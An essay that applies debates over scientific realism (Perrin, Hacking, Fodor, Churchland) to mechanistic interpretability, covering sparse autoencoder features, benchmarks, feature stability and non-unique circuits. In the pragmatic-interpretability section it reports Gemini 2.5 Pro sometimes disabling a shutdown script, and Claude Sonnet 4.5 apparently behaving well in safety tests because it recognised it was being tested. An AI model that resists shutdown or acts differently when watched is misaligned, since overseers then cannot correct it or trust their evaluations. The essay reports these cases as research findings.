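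In 2004 P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender objected that a theory's success is weak evidence of its truth unless we know the base rate, meaning the proportion of candidate theories that are true. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate theories are true, that every true theory passes a certain test, and that 5 per cent of the false ones pass by luck. About 50 false theories will pass along with the 10 true ones, so a passing theory has only about a one-in-six chance of being true. The same objection applies to the pessimistic induction, since nobody knows the proportion of true theories among all those that scientists could have proposed.

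A realist can reply by looking for harder tests. Suppose there were no molecules, and each of Perrin's five methods was equally likely to give any number from 40 to 120. The chance that all five numbers would fall within 8 of one another, as his did, is about 1 in 2,000. If only 1 in 2,000 false theories passes such a test, then on average about half a false theory passes along with the 10 true ones, so a theory that passes is about 95 per cent likely to be true.

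The figure of 10 in 1,000 is invented, and the calculation is too generous because the five methods share some assumptions about how grains behave. But it shows why agreement between unrelated methods is much better evidence than a theory's general record of success. Magnus and Callender sensibly concluded that philosophers should argue about particular entities instead of science in general. On that approach, the realist case for molecules is strong.

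### Using electrons to look for something else

Ian Hacking thought that arguments about explanation would never settle the matter. He became a realist when a friend described an experiment at Stanford to look for free quarks, particles that should carry a third of an electron's charge. The experimenters gradually changed the charge on a tiny ball of the metal niobium, spraying it with positrons to raise the charge and electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that "if you can spray them then they are real".

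Hacking's view, entity realism, is that we should believe in the entities we can manipulate to produce effects, even where our theories of them may be wrong. The Stanford physicists were using electrons to find out about quarks, not testing whether electrons exist. Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, explains that Hacking therefore accepted electrons, protons and photons, which physicists use as tools, but not neutrinos or black holes, which they only study.

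Hacking's main example was PEGGY II, a machine that fired electrons with their spins lined up so that physicists could study a different force. Its builders relied on a few "home truths" about electrons, such as their charge and spin, which they could accept without agreeing on a full theory. Hacking expected the machine to still work even if the best theory of electrons needed radical revision. He denied that he was inferring that electrons exist from the machine's success, because the engineers had to take electrons for granted before they could design it.

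But taking something for granted does not make it real. Miller points out that practising religious people cannot help acting as if God exists, and this gives nobody else a reason to agree. He thinks we can still read Hacking as offering a no-miracles argument, one that explains why the tools work so well. On that reading, Hacking is still part of the dispute over explanation, though he has chosen an unusually good fact to explain.

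To manipulate something, we have to be able to change it in a particular way and get a result that depends on what we changed. At Stanford, switching from electrons to positrons reversed the effect on the ball. The witch-doctors in Rorty's story give their patients a mould that the pneumonia demon dislikes, and the patients recover. The witch-doctors produce an effect, but they do not manipulate a demon, because nothing in their treatment depends on whether the demon is fat or red.

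Even careful manipulation can leave people wrong about what they are manipulating. Sidzińska, in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, discusses the chemist Georg Stahl, who transformed substances and thought he was adding and removing phlogiston. Chemists now say he was moving oxygen in the opposite direction. In the nineteenth century Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands to remove "cadaveric particles" picked up from corpses, and far fewer mothers died in his hospital. He was removing bacteria, although he had no theory of infection.

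Putnam raised the general problem in his London Review of Books review of *Representing and Intervening*. Physicists can describe the same manipulation as acting on electromagnetic fields or on distant bits of matter. "What we manipulate does not carry its own description," he wrote. Musgrave adds that someone who says they believe in hobgoblins, but has no beliefs about what hobgoblins do or are like, believes next to nothing. Sidzińska defends Hacking by granting that successful manipulation shows only that we are manipulating *some* entity or entities, not which. This saves the test, but the test then supports a much weaker claim than "there are electrons". To support that claim, we also need the home truths, which are themselves bits of theory, though well tested.

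Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, thinks the test can also lead us to believe in things that do not exist. In some materials, a place where an electron is missing behaves like a particle with a positive charge. Physicists can inject currents of these "holes" from one film of material into another, in effect spraying them. Gelfert says holes are only a collective effect of many real particles, but they are real by Wallace's standard, which counts useful quasi-particles as real. Either way, something in the material responds when physicists act on it, but their success does not show whether it is one thing or an arrangement of many.

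Failing Hacking's test also doesn't count against an entity, since nobody can manipulate a distant star. Hacking was willing to remain an anti-realist about some of the objects astronomers describe, but a simpler view is that using something as a tool is one of several good reasons to believe in it.

### Two realists who disagree about beliefs

Jerry Fodor applied the realist argument to everyday psychology. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he imagined a stranger telephoning from Arizona to invite him to lecture. If he agrees and says he will be on the three o'clock flight on Tuesday, the stranger can predict from those few words where he will be days later. Fodor thought that such predictions succeed because people have inner states that cause their behaviour and correspond to the sentences we use to describe their beliefs.

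He also argued that these states have parts. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. We should expect this if the brain builds both thoughts from the same parts, as English builds both sentences from the same words. It would be a strange coincidence if each thought were a single undivided state.

Paul Churchland accepted that everyday psychology is a theory and that its success or failure is evidence about what exists. But he thought it was a rather poor theory. In a 1981 paper he complained that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how someone can hit a moving car with a snowball, and that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. It also fits badly with what neuroscientists have discovered. He concluded that beliefs, like caloric, may turn out not to exist. Carnot's analysis of engines worked because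 caloric theory was right about some things, and a future neuroscientist might similarly explain why talk of beliefs works as well as it does.

Some of these complaints are unfair. People never meant talk of beliefs to explain sleep, and a theory can be right about one subject without covering another. Critics also asked how Churchland could *believe* that there are no beliefs. He replied that defenders of "vital spirit", once supposed to make things alive, could have argued in the same way that their critics would be dead without it. This is a good answer, because the objection assumes that only beliefs could do what people now say beliefs do.

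Fodor and Churchland both reject Rorty's idea that what exists depends on what is convenient to talk about. If scientists found nothing in the brain that matched our talk of beliefs, Fodor would have to admit that everyday psychology was false, even if nobody could manage without it. Churchland would have to admit that beliefs exist if scientists found structured states that matched this talk well, even if another vocabulary were easier to use. Dennett, who thought beliefs could be real patterns without matching separate brain states, would accept neither conclusion.

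The success of a way of talking also doesn't show what kind of thing explains that success. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, considers the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose gears calculate the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers describe one part, a pin that slides in a slot, in terms of the moon's uneven motion. This works because it helps them see how the parts affect one another, without first deciding what it takes for a gear to "represent" the moon. Richmond thinks neuroscientists talk about representations in the brain in the same way. If this is right, their success is evidence that the brain has a certain causal structure, but not that it contains a special ingredient called representation. Fodor's step from successful talk to matching inner sentences needs separate evidence that the brain has that kind of structure.

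*Five Theses on Instrumental Realism* applies Hacking's test to the supposed beliefs of a computer program. If programmers can change certain states and get reliable, repeatable effects, they are dealing with something real, though "belief" may not be the right word for it.

### What a new entity would have to pass

Chen and Hricko argue that realists need not choose a single test, because different tests suit different entities. The cases above suggest four.

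| Test | What supporters of a new entity must show | What they could still have wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explained success | The entity explains why talk of it works, better than any known rival does | The true explanation may be one nobody has thought of |
| Novel prediction | The theory gets right a result that nobody used to construct it | Only part of the theory may deserve the credit |
| Independent detection | Methods that rest on different assumptions agree about where it is, how much of it there is or how many there are | The methods may reveal little else about it |
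| Use as a tool | People can change it in known ways to investigate something else | It may be a collective effect, or they may have misdescribed it |

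## What researchers take interpretability findings to show

Some interpretability researchers think of the features inside a neural network much as Perrin thought of molecules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call features "unseen entities that we must posit and discover" and compare them to subatomic particles. Others treat features as a shorter way to describe the activations, or deny that a network builds the meanings of words out of features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided in 2025 to judge its methods mainly by whether they help with a task.

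### Explanations waiting to be extracted

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network does by how its parts work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a strange science because researchers can already read and change every number in the network but still don't understand it. They compare the researchers' position to that of a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is structure to find inside neural networks because networks generalise. A list of a pendulum's positions over an hour is very long, but an equation and a starting position reproduce all of it. A network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities of this kind, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that its internal structure reflects those regularities. They hold that the steps a network takes to compute an answer already explain the answer, and that researchers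 can extract that explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation of a neural network as faithful only to the extent that the intermediate steps it describes match the network's activations at each layer. This is a higher standard than predicting outputs. Suppose one program adds numbers by carrying digits and another looks up each sum in a table. Someone who thinks the second program carries digits will predict every answer correctly and still be wrong about how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations in interpretability to be causal, falsifiable and "ontic", a philosophical term meaning that they concern things that exist and not just our ways of thinking about them.

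Generalisation is good evidence that a network has some internal structure, but weaker evidence that the structure consists of parts people can name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if this is false. They also grant that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

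### Features as a shorter description

On a less demanding view, features are real patterns in Dennett's sense, so a set of features is real if it gives a shorter description of the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, but point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file and no easier to understand.

One way to score an SAE's dictionary is to count the bits needed to write it down and to describe activations with it. Suppose a network's activations represent coloured shapes. One dictionary has six entries (red, blue, green, circle, square, triangle) and uses two of them for each activation. Another has nine entries, such as "red circle", and uses one at a time. The sparsity penalty in SAE training favours the nine-entry dictionary because fewer of its entries are active at once. But choosing one colour and one shape takes 2 × log₂ 3, or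 about 3.17 bits, the same as choosing one of nine combinations (log₂ 9). The larger dictionary therefore saves no bits on each activation and takes more bits to write down.

The table assumes that there are 10,000 texts, that each direction takes 1,000 bits to record, and that small errors don't matter.

| Dictionary | Entries used per text | Bits for the dictionary | Bits for the texts | Total |
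|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six colours and shapes | 2 | 6,000 | 31,700 | 37,700 |
| Nine combinations | 1 | 9,000 | 31,700 | 40,700 |
| A separate entry for every text | 1 | 10,000,000 | 132,900 | 10,132,900 |

The last dictionary only memorises the data. It is as sparse as the second, so sparsity alone does not rule it out, but description length does.

As with Dennett's bars, the shorter description shows that there is a pattern but not what underlies it. Later layers might respond only to red circles, so colours and shapes need not be the computational steps that Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to find.

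### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used the coloured shapes in 2024 to show why a bigger dictionary isn't necessarily better. He was criticizing what he called the strong feature hypothesis, that a long enough list of features would completely describe a network. He thought many research plans depended on this hypothesis even if few researchers would defend it outright. The hypothesis combines claims about linearity, meaning and completeness, which need separate evidence.

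Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions. The strong version of linearity is that they represent *everything* this way. Finding more directions with a sparse autoencoder does little to support the strong version, because the method can only find directions.

Smith also argued, following Dennett, that a system can know something without representing it explicitly anywhere. If we explain how someone chooses a chess move by saying that they have a picture of the board in their head, we still have to explain how they choose a move on that inner board. The explanation eventually has to end in a process that simply produces good moves. The chess program AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it prefers one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, it may not represent its reasons anywhere. Smith would be surprised to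 find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, so he offers the example only to show what is possible.

The claim about meaning is that each direction stands for one thing that people can understand by itself. It is hard to say what counts as one thing. "Dog" covers many breeds, and a network might have a feature for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both. Some directions might also stand for nothing in the text. For example, a network might have something like the variable programmers use to count how many times a program has repeated a step. A researcher who labels features by reading the texts on which they are most active would probably not recognise it. In small language models, Smith found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but the texts on which they were most active suggested something more specific. He concluded that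 a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it.

Completeness matters most for safety, because some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. After finding millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the team at Anthropic suggested that there might be orders of magnitude more. One reason to think so is that a model can recite facts for which nobody has found a feature. Smith replied that this follows only if a model needs a separate feature for everything it knows. Bacteria behave in ways that spread their genes, although nothing inside a bacterium represents that goal. A model might similarly deceive people without a feature for deception.

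Finding a feature doesn't always explain much either. If we ask how a network recognises Arabic, "with an Arabic feature" is only the start of an answer. The feature might respond to Arabic letters or to Arabic grammar, and how a network recognises grammar is much harder to explain.

None of this counts against the features researchers have found. A feature can help someone find *an example* of worrying behaviour even if the list of features is incomplete, but a guarantee that a model is safe would require a complete list. Smith later wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong, not just doubtful, and that SAEs are useful for exploring a network approximately. He also thought that a mechanism that clearly does a job but can't easily be described in terms of directions would be evidence against the hypothesis. Its defenders could always loosen the definition of "feature", but the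 hypothesis would then predict much less.

### Are features the parts of meaning?

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks whether features could be the parts that make up the meanings of words. He argued earlier that language models suggest a form of holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. A model represents words as points in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. Two models may use different spaces, but they capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same neighbours in both.

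SAEs suggest a rival picture, in which "king" means what it does because the model combines features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. Grindrod argues that this picture does not follow from the fact that an SAE rebuilds each activation by adding features together. By analogy, if we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, we could rebuild many words from the same strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings.

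The features also don't look like basic meanings. When a small model processes "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby-Dick*, four features are noticeably active. One is for "grow" and related words, one for words that end in "-ing", one for words that predict "me" or "myself", and one for verbs about the body. The first captures nearly all of what "growing" means. In a random sample from a larger model, Grindrod found features for salt, air-conditioning systems and video compression standards. Some dictionaries have tens of millions of entries, far more than there are words, so there is no reason to expect their training to produce only basic meanings.

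Sparsity can also produce odd entries. If a dictionary has an entry for the name "Lily", an SAE can represent that name with one fewer feature by learning "women's names that aren't Lily" instead of "women's names". Grindrod therefore concludes that features are units of meaning on the same level as words. Features also have neighbours, as words do. Those for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall are close together in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he doubts that a point halfway between them would mean anything.

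Grindrod accepts that successful steering suggests features help cause what a model writes, so he is not an instrumentalist about them. He denies only that word meanings are made of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could agree, since the variables in a computation need not be basic meanings. Grindrod's evidence from the entries is also partly evidence about SAEs. The "Lily" example shows that the penalty can produce strange entries, but it doesn't show that the network itself divides names this way.

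### The pragmatic programme

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, sets these questions aside. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of features. The team later thought it had learned little about whether SAEs would ever give a full account of a network. According to Google DeepMind's summary, it gave up "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work directly on problems relevant to making advanced AI go well. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

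The team now begins with a proxy task, a test on today's models that should show whether a method will help with a larger goal. In its main example, which comes from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time in the company's existing safety tests, apparently because it could often tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this simpler steering method.

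The team also recommends trying the easiest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they did not need to look inside the network.

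This instrumentalism is about methods, and the team does not claim that features are fictions. It also accepts understanding as a legitimate goal if researchers test it with predictions that could fail. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team thinks they do better to collect examples of it.

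*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this way of judging research keeps "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". One critic of the original post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical benefits of their theories. The team replied that undirected research may well produce the biggest discoveries and some people should do it, but too many researchers already prefer it. The two sides disagree about how to spend research time, and both could be right about what features are.

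### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In early 2025 two groups compared SAEs with simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried to detect properties of texts from the activations of a model, Gemma-2-9B. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Ordinary probes used the activations directly, while SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 dictionary entries that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

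The researchers expected SAEs to help most when data were poor. If an SAE's entries match concepts the model uses, a probe that only has to choose among them should need fewer examples and be less easily misled. To test this, they used one set of examples to pick the best of several methods for each task, then measured how well the chosen method did on new examples. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options.

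With plenty of data, the SAE probe was the chosen method on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it made the average result slightly worse. It gave no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples, or with very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled up to half of the training examples, an SAE probe did no better than an ordinary one. SAE probes also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language.

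Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection. They took 500 concepts for each test from the labels of existing SAE entries and asked Gemma models to follow ordinary instructions while steering them towards a concept. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

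score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. So if someone asked for a recipe and the model wrote fluently but only about the Golden Gate Bridge, its answer would score zero.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (training the model further). Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse at both steering and detection than a simpler method, which takes the difference between average activations with and without the concept. The comparison was not quite equal, because the simpler method learned from labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE's feature for that concept was identified only by a label from another language model.

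In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that bad labels were part of the problem. They matched SAE entries to the tags that people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches in each case. They also chose a separate steering strength for each entry. On several forums, steering then came close to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but remained behind prompting. The SAEs got the concept into the text nearly as well as prompting did, so most of the remaining gap came from poorer instruction-following and less fluent writing. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to a model. Their result shows that some entries have much clearer effects than the earlier test suggested, but not that a typical entry does.

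Other results from 2026 are less favourable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test of two methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. A direction taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, and one taken from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

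Improvements in SAEs are also hard to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six tests from SAEBench, the standard set for comparing SAEs. On some settings, two of them gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. The most reliable test used the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, and rerunning it changed the score by only about 0.2 per cent. Even that test was poor at separating similar SAEs. The new design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier SAEs on SAEBench's smaller detection test but was only marginally better on the 113 tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that on one detection test, SAEs with parts left random came within 3 to 8 per cent of fully trained ones.

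So the 2026 work has improved the case for SAEs in steering but has done little to change the result on detection.

### What a test of usefulness can show

Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment is evidence about more than whether SAEs are convenient to use. The idea that SAE entries match the model's own concepts led them to expect an advantage when examples were scarce, but the advantage did not appear. As with any failed prediction, either the idea or one of the other assumptions could be wrong. For example, the SAEs might have missed the relevant concepts, or the tasks might have needed concepts that the model does not have.

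*SynthSAEBench* (2026) shows that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can detect features less well than an ordinary probe even when the features exist, so losing to a probe does not show that there are no features to find. The benchmark uses artificial activations made by adding together known directions from a list of 16,384, which leaves no doubt about which features are present. On a detection score where 1 is perfect, ordinary probes averaged 0.974 and the best SAE reached about 0.88.

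The steering results show the opposite problem. Prompting did best, but it works without identifying anything inside the network. Success at controlling a model is therefore not enough to show that a method has found the model's real structure.

One of the simple methods that beat SAEs takes the difference between two average activations, which is itself a direction. When this method detects a concept better than an SAE does, this counts against the SAE's dictionary as a way of finding directions, but not against features in general. The result supports the weaker claim that networks represent many concepts as directions.

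Whether a feature is useful depends on what people want to do. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a system that removes information about language from a model's representations so that a search in one language can find documents in another. The steering test strengthened the same kind of information to control which language a model wrote in. Either way, the information has to be in the activations before anyone can remove or strengthen it.

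*SynthSAEBench* builds linear features into its artificial data, so the data cannot settle the disagreement between Smith and the realists over whether real language models have such features.

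## Whether a network has one correct set of features

Suppose two researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same language model and get different lists of features. If both lists describe the activations equally well and predict the same behaviour, anyone who thinks features are really there has to say which list is right, or explain how both can be. Instrumentalists don't have this problem, because in their view people can choose whichever list is more useful.

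A realist can accept different lists of features for different purposes. A farmer can sort the animals in a field into dogs and sheep or into collies, greyhounds and merinos, and both lists are correct. A problem arises only when two descriptions conflict, as when one researcher thinks a network adds numbers by carrying digits and another thinks it looks up each sum in a table.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

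Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, which means the units have no smaller parts. They trained eight sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

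To compare SAEs of two sizes, the researchers added entries from the larger dictionary to the smaller one. If an added entry helped the smaller SAE rebuild activations more accurately, it had supplied missing information. If it made the SAE less accurate, the information was already there and was now counted twice. Some entries improved accuracy and others reduced it. One example of missing information is the 1,536-entry dictionary's entry for the phrase "make sure", which has no close counterpart in the 768-entry dictionary. Where that entry is active, the smaller SAE's error is 22 per cent higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's is only 13 per cent higher.

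Other new entries are finer versions of old ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. In an earlier study, a feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) split into three in a larger dictionary, including one for letters and one for digits.

Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also contain compounds, even though splitting makes these dictionaries seem closer to the smallest units. They trained a second SAE to rebuild each direction in a dictionary of 49,152 entries from about four of 2,304 more basic directions. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As with the coloured shapes, the sparsity penalty favours compounds. But the more basic directions accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the original ones, so the entries are not simply sums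 of these parts.

A larger dictionary of features can also make a general feature less reliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe a problem called absorption, in which, for example, a mathematics feature stays inactive on a text about algebra because a separate algebra feature is active. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate each feature, and found that features in larger dictionaries responded to the new texts less often on average. Anyone who treated such a dictionary as an inventory of the model's features might wrongly conclude that the model does not connect algebra with mathematics.

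Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of a few directions from one fixed dictionary, and that texts combine these directions in enough different ways. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer directions per text, and that any shorter dictionary must use at least twice as many directions on some texts. As an illustration, they imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This person can describe a tree in a forest only as a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", and would do better with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

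The theory predicts that larger dictionaries should keep the most common features of smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a text into a single list of numbers, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries. About 70 per cent of the directions in a 4,096-entry dictionary had a match in every larger one. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of texts, 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for a standard statistical method of finding the main directions in data. Some general features split as the dictionary grew and then came back. For example, the best entry for words starting with "a" became less accurate and then more accurate again. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more entries at once, so too strict a limit on how many they use may cause much of the splitting.

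These matches are approximate. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They usually count two directions as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees between them. That is still much closer than chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles.

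The theorem describes what follows if networks are built from such features, and Peng and colleagues accept that it does not prove they are. Their results are also compatible with those from GPT-2, since a larger dictionary can keep most of what a smaller one contains and add both new features and compounds. A realist can accept "scientist" and "Einstein" as features of the same network, just as the farmer accepts dogs and greyhounds.

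### Changing only the random seed

An SAE's training starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed, using the same texts in the same order. Each entry in an SAE has one direction that determines when it is active and another that it adds to rebuild the activation. They counted an entry as shared if both directions matched it to the same entry in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

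Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of about 33,000 entries. Two for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of about 131,000. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's entries had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries were easy to understand, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a list of the features the model truly uses.

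This is better evidence for instrumentalism than the results on size, because the network, the data and the method all stayed the same. But each SAE may have found a different part of a larger set of real features, just as two birdwatchers who each list a hundred of a forest's five hundred species may have few species in common. Alternatively, the SAEs may be dividing up the same information in different ways.

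Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for the second explanation. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. About 52 per cent of an SAE's entries recurred in at least 95 per cent of the others, and about 10 per cent recurred in almost none. The unstable entries more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Deleting them damaged the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable entries.

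Although individual unstable features did not recur, the subspace they spanned did. A subspace is the set of all points that some group of directions can reach, such as a flat sheet inside a room. Many different groups of directions can span the same subspace, so two SAEs can learn entirely different directions that span the same one. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this happens using artificial activations made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but an entry for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

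In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace is large. By their measure it has about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the activations, so finding that it recurs is less informative than finding that a single plane does. They also acknowledge that other causes might make some features unstable. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, which suggests that the stable features in the trained network depend on something it learned.

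Researchers can also make SAEs more consistent. In the same study, an older design had 81 per cent stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it rebuilt the activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and nearly as accurate.

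Even a perfectly stable dictionary would not guarantee a unique description of each activation. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this for some dictionaries, and a small example shows why. Suppose the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We can write the activation (1.6, 0.8) in two ways:

- 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8)
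- 1.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1)

Both use two entries and are exact, but they disagree about whether the third direction is present. Nelson and colleagues show that this ambiguity nearly disappears if the entries that occur together are distinct enough and occur in varied combinations. They designed an SAE to meet these conditions more closely, and it was more stable and more accurate than a standard one.

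They treat consistency between runs as necessary but not sufficient for finding a network's true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly warn that a feature's recurrence does not show that people have described it correctly. Widespread agreement can also be mistaken, as when generations of chemists explained heat as a fluid called caloric.

Dictionaries can also be about equally useful even when many of their features differ. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B. SAEs trained on 50 million pieces of text scored close to ones trained on 500 million on rebuilding activations and on several other tests, but they shared only 29 per cent of their features in one SAE design and 47 per cent in another. An instrumentalist would expect this, though the shared fraction was still rising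 as the researchers added data.

Researchers have also looked for structure that different models share. Two models whose activation vectors have different lengths cannot contain the same direction, but their features can have the same pattern of distances from one another. A 2024 study by Michael Lan and others, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that different language models have similar feature spaces. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which a model's algorithm for a task stayed fairly constant across training and model size, while the parts that carried it out changed. They suggest that the stable facts about a network may be at a higher level than single features.

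### Many circuits for one function

A network's algorithm may not be unique either. In interpretability, a circuit is a part of a network that does a particular job. For example, a network with four neurons could control a staircase light that should be on when exactly one of its two switches is up. Neuron P counts the switches that are up, Q is 1 if both are up, R is 1 if only the first is up, and S is 1 if only the second is up. The network computes P − 2Q + R + S and turns the light on if the total is above 0.5.

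| Switches up | P | Q | R | S | P − 2Q | R + S | Total | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | On |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | On |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |

If we delete R and S, the light still works, because P and Q compute "at least one, but not both". If we delete P and Q instead, it still works, because R and S compute "only the first, or only the second". Six of the fifteen possible selections of neurons control the light perfectly.

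We can learn more by changing neurons one at a time. With both switches up, setting Q to 0 raises the total to 2 and turns the light on, which would surprise someone who thought the network used only R and S. With neither switch up, setting R to 1 also turns the light on, which would surprise someone who thought it used only P and Q. Both people have found a real circuit, and their only mistake is thinking it is the whole mechanism.

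Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a real network on the same function, which logicians call XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, each with an average of about 536 interpretations as a combination of logic gates. There are so many interpretations partly because a neuron can take more than two values. P, for example, means "at least one switch is up" if we count it as "on" from 1 upwards, and "both are up" if we count it as "on" only at 2.

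Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. A match passed only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching neurons (a test of causal abstraction). They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. As they increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

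These numbers probably make the problem look worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network with spare capacity, like the one for the staircase light, can really contain the algorithm twice. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, so there is some reason to hope that large models, which perform many tasks, are less ambiguous. But the researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

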